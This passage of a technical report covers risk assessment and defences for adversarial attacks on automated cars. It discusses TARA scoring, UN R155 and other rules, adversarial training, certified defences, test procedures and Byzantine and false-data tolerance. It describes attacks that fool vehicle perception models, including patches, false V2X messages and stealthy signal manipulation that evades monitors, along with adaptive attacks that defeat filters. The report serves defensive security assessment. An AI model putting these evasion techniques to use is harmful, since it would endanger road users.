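| Knowledge of the item | Public information only: 0 | Confidential perception model: 7 |
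| Window of opportunity | Must act near the road without attracting attention: 4 | Can drive near the victim: 1 |
| Equipment | Standard: 0 | Specialised tools to take control of the car's software: 4 |
| Total and feasibility | 14, medium | 22, low |
| Risk value | 4 | 3 |

Changing one assumption can move either attacker by one or more ratings.

| Changed assumption | Total | Feasibility | Risk value |
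|---|---|---|---|
| Roadside: adapting the attack takes up to six months | 27 | Very low | 2 |
| Roadside: someone publishes a design that works on this car, so a layman can use it within a day | 4 | High | 5 |
| Insider: adapting the attack takes up to six months | 35 | Very low | 2 |
| Insider: anyone can copy the model from a second-hand unit, so it counts as public | 15 | Medium | 4 |
| Insider: the model is public and published software cuts the work to a week for a proficient user | 9 | High | 5 |

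Elapsed time has the largest effect on the score. Increasing it from one month to six adds 13 points, more than the combined widths of the medium and low bands. Most sign attacks on production cars failed, which supports the longer estimate for the roadside attacker, although those attacks aimed to hide signs rather than cause braking. The roadside score is one point above the high band, so rating the window of opportunity "easy" instead of "moderate" would raise the feasibility to high.

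The insider's feasibility rating depends largely on whether the perception model is really confidential. Breier and Hou would count knowledge as public unless evidence shows that the attacker needs controlled information and cannot recover it from another unit of the same type. By that rule, the rating is medium. The column applies only to cars that brake in response to shared data, which few cars do yet.

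The impact rating is also debatable. If the team rated the crash major instead of severe, the roadside attacker's risk value would fall from 4 to 3 under the matrix in *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* (2025).

One of the standard's quicker methods bases its feasibility rating only on how the attacker reaches the target. Attacks over a network are rated high, those from an adjacent network are rated medium, local ones low and physical ones very low. The insider, who has to be within radio range, would probably count as adjacent. A false sign fits none of these categories well, because the attacker has to visit the site but never touches the car. If the team classes it as physical, its feasibility is rated very low however easy the attack is. The other quick method, which uses part of a common scoring system for software flaws, has the same limitation.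 Breier and Hou calculate that a physical attack can score at most 0.91, and any score up to 1.05 counts as very low.

### Where the ratings fit adversarial examples badly

None of the five factors records how often an attack succeeds. Suppose 2,000 cars an hour pass a false sign, 1% of them use a vulnerable model, and one in ten of those brakes:

2,000 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 2 cars an hour

An attacker who wants to harm one particular driver gets the same feasibility score as one who wants to cause any crash at all, although the first would fail nine times out of ten and the second would have two chances an hour. In *RMF*, Schröder and Breier (2024) concluded that no single value could represent an attacker's effort against a driving model, and used four. An assessor can at least report the success rate per vehicle, with its confidence interval, beside the rating.

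Single-word ratings are even harder to check. In *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026) considered a sticker on a vehicle that makes a detector report an empty road. They rated the impact high, the feasibility medium because the attacker has to get close, and the risk high. They did not score the five factors, so a reader cannot tell which new fact would change the result. They usefully combine the TARA with a functional-safety analysis, which also covers whether a driver could regain control, and this is impossible in a car with no driver to take over.

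#### Published attacks and software updates

Publishing an attack can change its feasibility rating. Breier and Hou give the example of an attack that uses electromagnetic pulses to disturb a car computer's security check. The first attacker needs months of work and scores 27, which is rated as very low feasibility. Someone who repeats the published attack on their own car scores 11, which is rated as high, although the car has not changed. An adversarial example could spread even faster if others need only a file and a printer to reproduce it.

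Breier and Hou recommend rating such attacks from the start on the assumption that the attacker is repeating a known method. They also recommend giving a component no credit for resistance until its maker has evidence of it, and reopening the rating when someone publishes a relevant attack. They wrote these rules for hardware, but the rules also suit learned models. A high score for elapsed time implies that the model is hard to fool, and the maker should have to support that claim with tests.

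A software flaw often has a specific cause that a developer can correct, but a weakness in a neural network may be spread across millions of weights. Retraining the network against one adversarial pattern may leave it vulnerable to others. New weights can also change how the car detects ordinary objects, so the maker has to repeat its safety tests before releasing an update. In the meantime, the maker can reduce the risk by requiring a second source of evidence before the car brakes hard, or avoid it by switching the function off.

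#### Attacks that detectors miss

Standard risk values also don't account for whether the attack would be detected. In *Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems and Its Implications for ISO/SAE 21434* (ud din and Ahmed, 2026), a simulated attacker on a car's internal network alters one signal, the car's reported position in its lane. The false values follow the normal pattern of network traffic. At 20 km/h, the car drifted up to 1.25 metres from its intended path and stayed outside its lane for about nine seconds. Each of the seven monitors raised alarms on at most 2.4% of samples, compared with a 1% false-alarm rate in normal driving.

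An attacker with the car's confidential design data scored 21 points, or low feasibility. One who used only recorded network traffic did the same damage with 8 points, or high feasibility. The second attack therefore had a risk value of 5, but so did four cruder attacks that at least one monitor detected easily. To separate them, ud din and Ahmed propose a new formula:

R = 1 + I × F × E

I and F are numerical values for impact and feasibility, and E is the share of attacked samples that the best monitor misses. For a severe, highly feasible attack, I × F is 4. The best monitor misses 98% of samples from the hidden attack, which scores 4.9, and 34% of samples from the attack that freezes the signal, which scores 2.4.

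The formula lowers an attack's risk score when a monitor detects it, even if the attack still affects the car. Blocking the position signal completely scores only 1, the minimum, because one monitor always detects the missing data, yet the simulated car still went about a metre off course. The low score is justified only if the car responds to the alarm safely and in time.

### Simpler ways to cause the same harm

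*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) questions whether an attacker would bother with adversarial examples. Someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over or put a bag over it. That takes no knowledge of machine learning, works in any light and from any angle, and fools every model. Signs also blow over in the wind, so carmakers have to deal with missing signs anyway. The paper mainly criticizes research on perturbations too small to see, having found no convincing real case in which an attacker needed them.

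Breier and Hou offer a test that makes this objection precise. One attack path dominates another if it can cause at least the same damage and needs no more of any of the five factors. As long as the easier path exists, the harder one cannot raise the risk rating. Throwing an object onto a motorway takes almost no time or skill and needs much the same opportunity as the roadside attack, so it dominates that attack if the damage is one car braking. The insider also has an easy alternative, braking hard in front of the victim. The objection is therefore correct for a single crash with one victim.

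However, the damage can differ. False data sent by radio can reach every car in range, and a pattern that fools one car may fool thousands with the same software. A hacker who has taken over several connected cars could send false data from another country, while someone must be at the scene to throw an object. The object also remains as evidence, and other drivers can see it and slow down, but if only the deceived car brakes, the driver behind has no warning.

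*Motivating the Rules of the Game* accepts that a less noticeable attack can be easier to deny and go on longer before anyone detects it. The five factors do not include the attacker's risk of arrest or injury, which may determine their choice of method. An assessor should therefore write separate damage scenarios for one crash and for many at once, and apply the dominance test to each.

### Malicious use so far

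As of early December 2026, there appears to be no publicly confirmed case of anyone using an adversarial example to harm or disrupt a car on a public road. The known successful attacks are demonstrations by researchers.

People interfere with automated cars by simpler means than adversarial examples. In Denver, a man has repeatedly stopped Waymo's driverless taxis by pulling in front of them, surrounding them with traffic cones and throwing eggs. Tangermann (2026), in *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones*, reports that the incidents cost the company about $2,000 and that prosecutors did not press charges. Police count about 30 eggings since September, according to Stumpf, in *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months*. The cars recognise the cones correctly and stay out of the area they mark, so the cones are not adversarial examples. In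 San Francisco, the District Attorney charged a man with vandalising Waymo cars, one of which allegedly had its top sensor damaged.

A patterned wrap on a Toyota comes closer. It stopped surveillance cameras from recognising the vehicle as a car, according to Carscoops' *A Hacker Wrapped A Toyota And Flock's Cameras Couldn't Tell* (2026), but it targeted those cameras rather than another car's driving system.

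The lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence that none have happened. A car that brakes for a false object looks like one that brakes because of an ordinary detection error. Unless the car saves its sensor data and someone inspects the site soon afterwards, investigators may never learn the cause. The Denver case suggests that people who want to disrupt driverless cars will choose easy methods as long as those work.

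### What the rules require

| Rule or standard | Status | Adversarial inputs | Evidence an assessor would expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 155 | Binding where adopted, including the EU | By implication | Certified management system, risk assessment, protections and test results |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | Voluntary, widely used for Regulation No. 155 | By implication | A TARA and a cybersecurity case |
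| ISO 21448 | Voluntary | Excludes deliberate attacks | Analysis and tests of conditions that trigger unsafe behaviour |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Voluntary | Through its guidance on robustness | A safety argument for the AI component, with robustness tests |
| EU AI Act | Binding, but mostly indirect for cars | Named | Whatever future vehicle rules require |
| US federal vehicle rules | Self-certification, with voluntary cybersecurity guidance | Named in the guidance | No cybersecurity approval file; records if regulators investigate a defect |
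| China's GB 44495-2024 | Binding | By implication | Management-system audit, inspection and vehicle tests |

#### UN Regulation No. 155

Regulation No. 155 has applied to all new vehicles in the EU since July 2024 and to new vehicle types in Great Britain since June 2026, according to VicOne's *UN R155 compliance*. The official text, UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), requires a manufacturer to have a certificate for its cybersecurity management system, valid for up to three years. For each vehicle type, the manufacturer must also carry out an exhaustive risk assessment that covers interactions with external systems, and test its protections before approval. After approval, it must report on new attacks at least once a year.

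The approval authority checks the documents and tests a sample of the protections on a vehicle, focusing on risks that the assessment rated high. If the manufacturer rates an attack as low risk, anyone outside the company is therefore less likely to test for it. The authority must refuse approval if the manufacturer's own tests were insufficient. The Italian Type Approval Authority (2022) has published a model report for these assessments and tests.

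The regulation's list of threats includes malicious V2X messages, one attacker posing as many vehicles, and manipulation of the information a sensor collects, such as using a magnet to mislead a gearbox sensor. It does not mention adversarial examples, but manufacturers must also consider any other relevant risk. The regulation may not cover altered road signs, because it defines cybersecurity as protection against cyber threats to electrical or electronic components, and an attacker can alter a sign without touching any such component.

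Some of the listed protections would not stop an insider with valid certificates. The vehicle must verify that each V2X message is authentic and unaltered to protect against malicious messages, and the list calls for secure storage of cryptographic keys to counter an attacker posing as many vehicles. If a listed protection is not sufficient, the manufacturer must find another. An assessor can therefore ask for misbehaviour detection or a comparison with the car's own sensors, and for results from tests against an insider. Regulators at a 2022 workshop also warned against using the threat list as a checklist, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2022).

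#### Safety standards and the EU AI Act

ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a fault, for example when low sun prevents a working camera from detecting a pedestrian. It leaves deliberate attacks to cybersecurity standards. A striped fence that happens to confuse a stereo camera falls under ISO 21448, but the same stripes painted by an attacker fall under ISO/SAE 21434. The teams applying the two standards should share their test results, because the weakness in the camera is the same.

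Pavlitska and colleagues consider ISO/PAS 8800, on AI safety in road vehicles, the most comprehensive of these documents on machine-learning risks. It directly addresses poor robustness and recommends robustness testing and redundancy. They note that UL 4600, a voluntary American safety standard, explicitly identifies adversarial vulnerabilities and requires rigorous justification of safety claims.

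Article 15 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to have measures against adversarial examples where appropriate. But Article 2 exempts vehicles covered by type-approval law from most of the Act, including this requirement. Instead, the Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes new type-approval rules for AI safety components. The Act therefore affects cars indirectly, although Pavlitska and colleagues describe it as mandating robustness in automated driving.

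#### The United States and China

The United States has no equivalent of type approval. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, and the road-safety regulator, NHTSA, can order a recall if it finds a safety defect. Its 2022 cybersecurity guidance is voluntary but unusually specific, and lists altered road signs, lidar spoofing and inputs that cause false positives in machine-learning systems as risks for manufacturers to consider. A separate Commerce Department rule from 2025 restricts connected-car technology linked to China or Russia. It covers who supplies the software and hardware, and doesn't require manufacturers to test how a model responds to false inputs.

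China's mandatory standard GB 44495-2024 has applied to newly approved vehicle types since January 2026. Like Regulation No. 155, it sets requirements for both the manufacturer's management system and the vehicle. It also requires the vehicle to check that certificates are valid in direct V2X communication.

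## Making the models harder to fool and testing the result

UN Regulation No. 155 does not mention adversarial examples, so each manufacturer has to choose its own defences and its own way of testing them. Manufacturers can train the model on adversarial examples, use a method that provably resists certain changes to the input, or filter suspicious inputs before they reach the model.

### Adversarial training

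Ordinary training lowers the loss on the training data, whereas adversarial training lowers it on the worst version of each input that an attacker could produce. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write this as a minimum-maximum problem:

minimise over θ: E[ maximum over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the weights, S is the set of perturbations the attacker may use, and E is the average over the training data. The inner maximization is the problem the attacker tries to solve. Each training step runs an attack such as projected gradient descent against the current weights, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the resulting adversarial examples.

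Suppose one setting of the weights gives a loss of 0.1 on clean images and 2.0 under the worst perturbation, while another gives 0.3 and 0.6. Adversarial training would select the second setting because its loss under the worst perturbation is lower, even though ordinary training would select the first for its lower loss on clean images.

Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network. Mądry and colleagues restarted projected gradient descent from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses were all similar. This suggests that the method gets close to the worst case, but doesn't prove it.

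Training takes much more computation when each step includes an attack. A ten-step attack adds ten passes through the network for each ordinary one, so training takes about 11 times as long. The most robust models also need far more data. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (Habibi, Ziu and colleagues, 2026) cites a training run of more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations on CIFAR-10, a standard set of photographs 32 pixels wide. A processor performing 10¹⁴ operations a second would need about four months. After training, the network runs as fast as any other of its size, but Mądry and colleagues found that robust networks have to be considerably larger.

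Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on clean images. For *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared 186 adversarially trained models with ordinary ones. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the robust models were on average 8.5 percentage points less accurate than ordinary models with the same architecture. The most robust CIFAR-10 model classified 93.6% of clean images correctly, but only 75.3% when an attacker could change each pixel value by up to about 3% of its range.

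Under this formula, training lowers the loss only for perturbations in S, so the protection is narrow. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) reports that robustness at one perturbation budget does not carry over to others. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten models against several ways of measuring perturbation size and found an average worst-case gap of 23.5 percentage points. A model trained against faint changes to the whole image may therefore have little protection from a sticker.

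### Results on driving tasks

In *AdROD*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on stop signs with adversarial patches and attacked it with patches on other objects. They compared it with their defence, AdROD, which uses random numbers to generate ten slightly different detectors for each frame. Each detector receives the image with its pixels shuffled differently within small blocks, so a patch that fools one may not fool the others. AdROD trains only on clean images. The table shows the share of frames in which digitally added patches succeeded.

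| Attacked object | No defence | Adversarial training on stop signs | AdROD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign, four attacks | 38–85% | 9–19% | 15–22% |
| Person, two attacks | 59–69% | 65–68% | 9–17% |
| Traffic light, two attacks | 44–73% | 23–48% | 10–20% |
| Car, two attacks | 87–91% | 50–61% | 25–29% |

Adversarial training worked best on the signs it covered. It did not consistently protect the detection of people, and one of the two attacks on that class became more successful. Both defences slightly reduced average precision on clean images, from 56.2 to about 54.

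AdROD's results also varied with the test. On the team's own outdoor track, a printed patch succeeded in 2.5% of frames. A vehicle security challenge run by a third party used a different camera and a car moving at 20 km/h. In that test, two versions of the patch succeeded in 31% and 22% of frames with the defence, compared with 76% and 72% without it. An assessor should give more weight to the second test, because a manufacturer cannot choose the conditions in which its cars are attacked.

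Running ten detectors cut the frame rate on a vehicle computer from 67 to 5.4 frames per second. A second version, AdROD-II, starts the extra detectors only when a tracked object vanishes abruptly, and averaged 13.9 frames per second under attack. In a closed-loop simulation with an altered stop sign, neither version missed a stop at speeds up to 35 km/h, while the undefended car missed more stops as its speed increased. At 40 km/h, AdROD-II occasionally missed a stop because it had too few frames to start tracking the sign. AdROD does not address false objects, so it would not help against false signs, which may be easier for an attacker to exploit.

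Adversarial training is harder for systems that use one large network from sensors to planned path. *Module-wise Adaptive Adversarial Training for End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (2024) points out that the parts of these systems have different objectives, so making each part robust on its own may not improve the final plan. Some driving research uses "adversarial training" to mean practice against hostile traffic instead of altered inputs. *From Attacks to Curricula* (2026) reports a 26% relative reduction in crash rate from a better choice of these traffic scenarios, but this does not show whether a system can resist stickers or false sensor data.

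### Randomised smoothing

Adversarial training gives no proof that an attack will fail, but randomised smoothing does for small changes. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) make many copies of an image, add random noise to each, classify them and return the most common label. A small perturbation changes the distribution of noisy copies only slightly, so it can change only a limited share of their labels and cannot overturn a large enough majority.

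The proof gives a certified radius R, the distance within which no perturbation can change the result:

R = (σ / 2) × [Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)]

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the two most common labels, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. For σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, the two values of Φ⁻¹ are 1.28 and −1.28, so

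R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64

This is a Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to every value in the image. If each colour value runs from 0 to 1, turning a single pixel from black to white changes its red, green and blue values by 1 each. The distance is √3, or 1.73, which is outside the radius. A sticker covering 20 by 20 pixels that changes every colour value by 0.5 produces a distance of 17.3, or 27 times the radius. The guarantee therefore covers faint changes spread over an image, but not a sticker on a sign.

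More noise increases the radius only if the classifier can still recognise the image. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified the correct label for 49% of images at a radius of 0.5, using a classifier with 67% ordinary accuracy. At a radius of 3, they certified 12% of images, using a classifier with 44% ordinary accuracy.

The probabilities also have to be estimated by sampling, so the guarantee has a small chance of being wrong. Using more noisy copies improves the estimate but takes longer. Wu and colleagues' undefended detector ran at 67 passes a second, and at that speed 10,000 copies of one image would take two and a half minutes.

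Recent work has reduced some of these drawbacks. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, remove the noise with an image-generating model before classification and train the classifier to handle that model's errors. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, avoid sampling by building a network whose output cannot change faster than its input. Dividing the leading label's margin by the maximum rate of change gives a radius within which the label is guaranteed to stay the same. Their networks have one to two billion parameters, far more than earlier ones of this kind. Both methods still measure changes to the input by Euclidean distance, so neither solves the problem of stickers.

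### Defences certified against patches

Other certified defences assume that the attacker can change only a limited area of the image, but can change it in any way. PatchCleanser, published in 2022, blanks out part of the image with a square mask, classifies the rest and repeats this with the mask in other positions. The positions overlap so that, wherever a patch of the assumed size is placed, at least one mask covers it completely. With that mask applied, the attacked and clean images are identical.

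If the labels disagree, the method adds a second mask. A wrong label caused by the patch changes when the second mask covers the patch, which shows that the label was unreliable. When the first mask already covers the patch, the label is correct and stays the same wherever the second mask goes. This holds if the classifier labels the clean image correctly under every mask and every pair of masks. With 36 masks, that means 36 + 630 = 666 checks, and a single error prevents certification.

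Traffic signs often fail these checks because a mask can hide the digits on a speed limit sign. Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, found that an ordinary classifier could be certified on only 4.8% of German traffic sign images. Training the classifier on masked signs raised this to 60.0%. Accuracy on clean images was 93.7% with the defence and 99.2% for an ordinary classifier without it.

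The certificate assumes one square patch covering at most 2.4% of the image. If a 76 cm stop sign filled the image, the patch could be about 12 cm wide. The guarantee does not cover a larger patch or several separate ones, such as the black and white stickers in the best-known stop sign test. Saxena and colleagues also added the patches digitally to images already cropped to the sign, so the result does not cover a detector that first has to find the sign.

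An engineer also needs the clean image and its correct label to issue the certificate. The 60% therefore applies only to the test set, and a car approaching an unfamiliar sign cannot determine whether that sign belongs to the certified share. *MRCert* (2026) presents the first masking method that can certify the recovered label when the image already contains a patch. Most of this work still assumes a known patch size, and *CertMask* (2025) leaves patches of unknown size to future research.

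Certified defences also exist for detectors. According to *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025), DetectorGuard can guarantee that hiding a certified object either fails or triggers an alert, with less than 1% loss of performance on clean images. The alert does not tell the car where the hidden object is. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested DetectorGuard and another certified defence, ObjectSeeker, on images of people with one or two patches. Both had an average precision of about 68 to 72, while the best uncertified defences exceeded 80. In Wu and colleagues' tests, ObjectSeeker took nearly 100 times as long as an undefended detector. For now, patch certificates are more useful for comparing classifiers than for protecting a moving car.

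### Filters and attack detectors

A filter is meant to remove the perturbation before the image reaches the model. In Wu and colleagues' tests, compressing the image reduced the success rate of one stop sign attack only from 70% to 68%. A filter that smooths areas of sharp contrast reduced it to 49%, but also lowered average precision on clean images by nine points. The same filter made a patch with a smooth texture slightly more successful. A program that finds and removes patches stopped most attacks on traffic lights but none of the extra errors on stop signs.

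Filters often fail once the attacker knows how they work. Cohen and colleagues note that stronger attacks later broke many defences that had seemed to work, which was a main reason researchers developed certified defences. Zheng and colleagues tested 11 patch defences and found that adaptive attacks could get past many of them. One that resisted, PAD, took about 30 seconds per image. In physical tests it also tended to mistake people for patches, so it could remove pedestrians from the image.

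Detectors for false messages and shared data need the same kind of testing. VehiGAN was tested against one-step attacks, and most shared-perception defences were tested against fixed attacks. These tests do not show what an attacker could do after studying the defence.

### A test procedure

1. Fix the threat model and define success before testing. For a stop sign, success could mean that the car crosses the line without stopping.
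2. Measure errors without an attack, both with and without the defence.
3. Attack the complete defended system, including its filters, tracking and other sensors, using full knowledge of how the defence works. If the defence is random, average the slopes over many random draws. Habibi and colleagues used 20.
4. Strengthen the attack with more steps, new starting points and larger perturbations until it succeeds or clearly stops improving. Add black-box and transfer attacks as a check.
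5. Repeat the tests in different weather and light, at different distances and angles, and on every camera and computer the manufacturer plans to use.
6. Test the strongest attacks in a closed loop at several speeds, with the defence running at the frame rate it achieves in the car.
7. Report every attack tried, the number of independent trials and a confidence interval for each result.

Errors on clean data matter because cars meet far more ordinary signs than altered ones. Suppose attackers alter one sign in 100,000, and a defence cuts their success rate from 70% to 15%, preventing 5.5 errors per million signs. If the defence also lowers accuracy on ordinary signs by 0.1 percentage points, it adds 1,000 errors per million. Tracking may correct many of these, and an attacker may choose a place where an error is more dangerous, but the manufacturer still has to show that the added protection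 is worth the lost accuracy.

Tests that cover only a narrow range of distances or viewing angles can be misleading, because results can vary widely with both. Wu and colleagues' printed patch had no effect on an undefended detector from 20 to 12 metres away, succeeded in every frame from 8 to 4 metres, and became less effective again at closer range. In Zheng and colleagues' physical tests, defences did worst when the camera was within 30 degrees of straight ahead, the usual view of a pedestrian crossing in front of a car.

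How far a test result applies also depends on the vehicle's sensors. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* describes Tesla's system as using cameras without lidar, while Waymo's latest system has 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars. A patch that hides an object from a camera could have very different effects on the two systems.

### What a limited number of tests can show

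If an attack fails in all 30 independent trials, its true success rate could still be substantial. With a true rate of p, the probability of 30 failures is (1 − p)³⁰. The 95% upper limit is the value of p for which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)³⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) = 0.095

The tests therefore cannot rule out a success rate of about 10%. When no trial succeeds, the highest rate that cannot be ruled out is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials, so showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a success.

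Thirty similar frames from one approach provide less evidence than 30 independent trials. The rates from the third-party vehicle test match counts out of 29 and 32 frames. Even if those frames were independent, 9 successes in 29 would give a 95% confidence interval of about 17% to 49%. The sample was also small in *Auto-ART*, whose check for misleading gradients recognised 11 of 12 known cases (92%), so the true rate could be little more than 60%.

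The limit also applies only to the attack tested. An attacker can try many designs, discard those that fail and keep one that works. If each new design had an independent 5% chance of defeating the defence, an attacker who tried 30 would have a 79% chance of finding at least one that worked. Driving past the same sticker more times would not reveal this risk, so testers need to vary the design as well as repeat each test.

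### Signs of a misleading result

Some defences make the model's gradients useless to an attacker without removing the model's weakness, a problem researchers call gradient masking. A white-box attack that relies on gradients then fails, but an attack that does not use them may succeed. Testers can often see signs of this and other faults in a test.

| Result | Likely problem |
|---|---|
| A black-box attack beats a white-box attack | The white-box attacker could have used the same method, so the white-box test was too weak |
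| A one-step attack beats a repeated attack | The repeated attack has unsuitable settings or misleading slopes |
| Success stays low however large the perturbation | The attack is faulty, since an unlimited attacker could replace the whole image |
| Knowing the defence makes the attacker less successful | The test did not find the best attack available to the informed attacker |
| Researchers built the attack only against the undefended model | The result measures transfer, not resistance to an adaptive attack |
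| The score counts patches found, not objects detected | Finding a patch does not always restore the object |

Saxena and colleagues' 85.7% accuracy under attack has the fifth problem because they built the patches against the undefended classifier. Their 60% certified figure avoids this problem because the proof covers any patch within its limits. Zheng and colleagues found the last problem in earlier studies: the defence that located patches most accurately was not the one that best prevented successful attacks.

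AdROD's adaptive tests show the fourth sign. An attacker who knew only the ordinary detector succeeded in 19.5% of frames, while one who knew everything except the random numbers, and optimised the patch against ten generated detectors, succeeded in only 16.9%. The second attacker's patches also hid the traffic sign from the undefended detector in just 23% of frames, compared with 73% for the simpler attack, so the optimisation was failing even at the easier task. The most successful adaptive attack used two generated detectors and reached 25.7%, which is a minimum for what an informed attacker could achieve.

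## Designing a system that tolerates false data

Even a well-defended model sometimes accepts a false input, so the car's other systems have to keep it safe when that happens. The usual method is to compare several sources. Suppose three sources report a stopped lorry 30 metres ahead. If an attacker changes one reading to 50 metres, the mean rises to 36.7, but the median, or middle value, stays at 30. If the attacker changes two readings to 50 metres, the median also becomes 50. A car travelling at 20 metres per second and braking at 8 metres per second squared needs 25 metres to stop, so it must start braking within 0.25 seconds to avoid the lorry. With the false median, it would calculate that it could wait 1.25 seconds.

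If fewer than half the readings are false, the median lies between the lowest and highest genuine readings. Researchers have worked out comparable limits for computer networks, power grids and control systems. Each limit applies to a different part of a connected car.

### Agreeing on the same data

Two computers that each calculate a median will agree only if they received the same readings. A malicious source can send 30 to one and 50 to the other. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) compares this to generals who must agree on a plan by messenger although some of them are traitors. It proves that with unsigned messages, reaching agreement despite m traitors requires at least 3m + 1 generals in total.

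Three participants cannot reliably agree if one of them sends false data. Suppose a sensor signals computer A to brake, but computer B reports that the sensor signaled it not to. Either the sensor sent conflicting signals or B's report is false, and A cannot tell which because it receives the same messages in both cases. With a third computer, each one can forward the sensor's signal to the other two and follow the majority of the three values it then holds. If one computer forwards false data, the other two still have two correct copies out of three. If the sensor sends conflicting signals, all three computers end up with the same set of values and make the same choice.

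Signatures remove the 3m + 1 limit, because nobody can alter a signed message while forwarding it, and two conflicting messages signed by the same sender expose that sender. Vehicles sign their V2X messages, but many messages inside a car are unsigned. Georgia Tech found flaws in CAN XL that let one computer send conflicting data to different systems in this way.

Agreement does not make the data true. Lamport and colleagues point out that if an input device supplies a meaningless value, their method only ensures that every honest computer uses the same one. The method is therefore useful for backup computers within one car, or for several cars deciding who merges first, but not for a single car deciding whether the lorry exists.

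The method also assumes that messages arrive within a known time and that clocks are synchronised, which is hard to guarantee over a radio link between moving cars. Tolerating m traitors takes m + 1 rounds of messages. For ten cars and three traitors, the basic version needs up to 9 × 8 × 7 × 6 = 3,024 messages to agree on one value. Combining messages reduces this number, but the method still needs four rounds. At ten messages a second, four rounds take 0.4 seconds, and a car moving at 20 metres per second travels 8 metres in that time.

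### False data that fits the equations

A receiver can also check whether measurements are consistent with each other. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, showed how an attacker can defeat this check. Power-grid operators use a model of the form

z = Hx + e

Here x is the list of unknown quantities, z is the list of meter readings, H is a matrix describing how they are related, and e is the measurement error. The operator calculates the best estimate x̂ and the residual z − Hx̂, the part of the readings that the estimate doesn't explain. A large residual triggers an alarm. If the attacker adds Hc to the readings, the estimate moves to x̂ + c, and the new residual is

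(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

The residual is unchanged however large the error c is. Suppose a car reports a position of 0 metres, a position of 20 metres one second later, and a constant speed of 20 metres per second. Changing only the second position to 30 metres creates a conflict of 10 metres, but changing the positions to 5 and 30 metres and the speed to 25 metres per second keeps the reports consistent.

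An attacker on a power grid often needs to control only a few meters, because each unknown quantity affects only a few readings. In a simulated grid with 1,122 meters, controlling ten was usually enough to put a chosen error into one quantity. A connected car can be more vulnerable, since a vehicle hidden behind a truck may appear in only one sender's messages.

The attack assumes that the operator uses a linear model and that the attacker knows H and controls the right meters. Liu, Ning and Reiter note that a grid's configuration is generally hard to obtain. A car has no such protection, because the equations linking position, speed and acceleration are basic physics. The result applies most directly to misbehaviour detectors that compare the fields of one sender's messages, and explains why they can miss a constant position offset.

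Learned detectors have the same weakness. Fang, Blum and colleagues (2025), in *Cyber Security of Sensor Systems for State Sequence Estimation*, point out that a detector trained on normal trajectories accepts any normal trajectory, even one the real object isn't following. They add a second check, which predicts the next reading from earlier data that the system judged genuine. Against attackers who did not know about the defence, it performed almost as well as a system that was told which sensors were false. But a car that has just come into radio range has no such history, so the second check has little data to predict from when the first false message arrives.

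### How many false sensors a car can tolerate

An attacker cannot keep the residual unchanged if enough honest sensors measure the same quantity. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, worked out how many are enough, using the model

x(t + 1) = Ax(t)

y(t) = Cx(t) + e(t)

The state x might contain a car's position and speed. A describes how the state changes, C describes what each sensor measures, and y is the list of readings. The error e is zero for correct sensors and can be any size for false ones. The receiver can always recover the true state despite q false sensors only if any two different states would, over time, produce different readings on more than 2q sensors. For example, if two of four sensors read 30 metres and the other two read 50, the receiver cannot tell which pair is false.

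A system can therefore tolerate false data only if it comes from fewer than half of its sensors. Fawzi and colleagues prove that almost all systems of this form reach that limit, but a car can easily be an exception. Suppose a car estimates its position separately from satellites, lidar and a camera, and also has four wheel-speed sensors. A wheel-speed sensor gives the same reading wherever the car is, so only the other three sensors can distinguish one position from another. The car can therefore tolerate only one false position source, although the limit for seven sensors is three.

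The model assumes that the attacker controls the same sensors throughout and that nothing else disturbs the readings. *Attack-Resilient H2, H-infinity, and L1 State Estimator* (2018) allows for noise and reaches a similar condition. If ρ sensors give false readings, it must be possible to remove any 2ρ sensors and still track every quantity whose errors would not shrink to zero on their own. Errors in a car's position do not, so the car needs this redundancy.

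Identifying the false sensors can also take a lot of computation. The best method looks for the smallest set of false sensors that explains the readings. Ten sensors can form 1,024 possible sets, but 30 can form more than a billion. Faster methods exist, though they may tolerate fewer false sensors.

These results apply best to sensors that measure the car's own motion, because the computer has access to the steering and braking commands. *Secure State Estimation For Cyber Physical Systems Under Sensor Attacks* (2014) cites an attack in which researchers spoofed the wheel-speed sensors of anti-lock brakes without tampering with the car's electronics. The results apply less well to other road users, because no known equation predicts when another driver will brake.

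### One attack, many false sources

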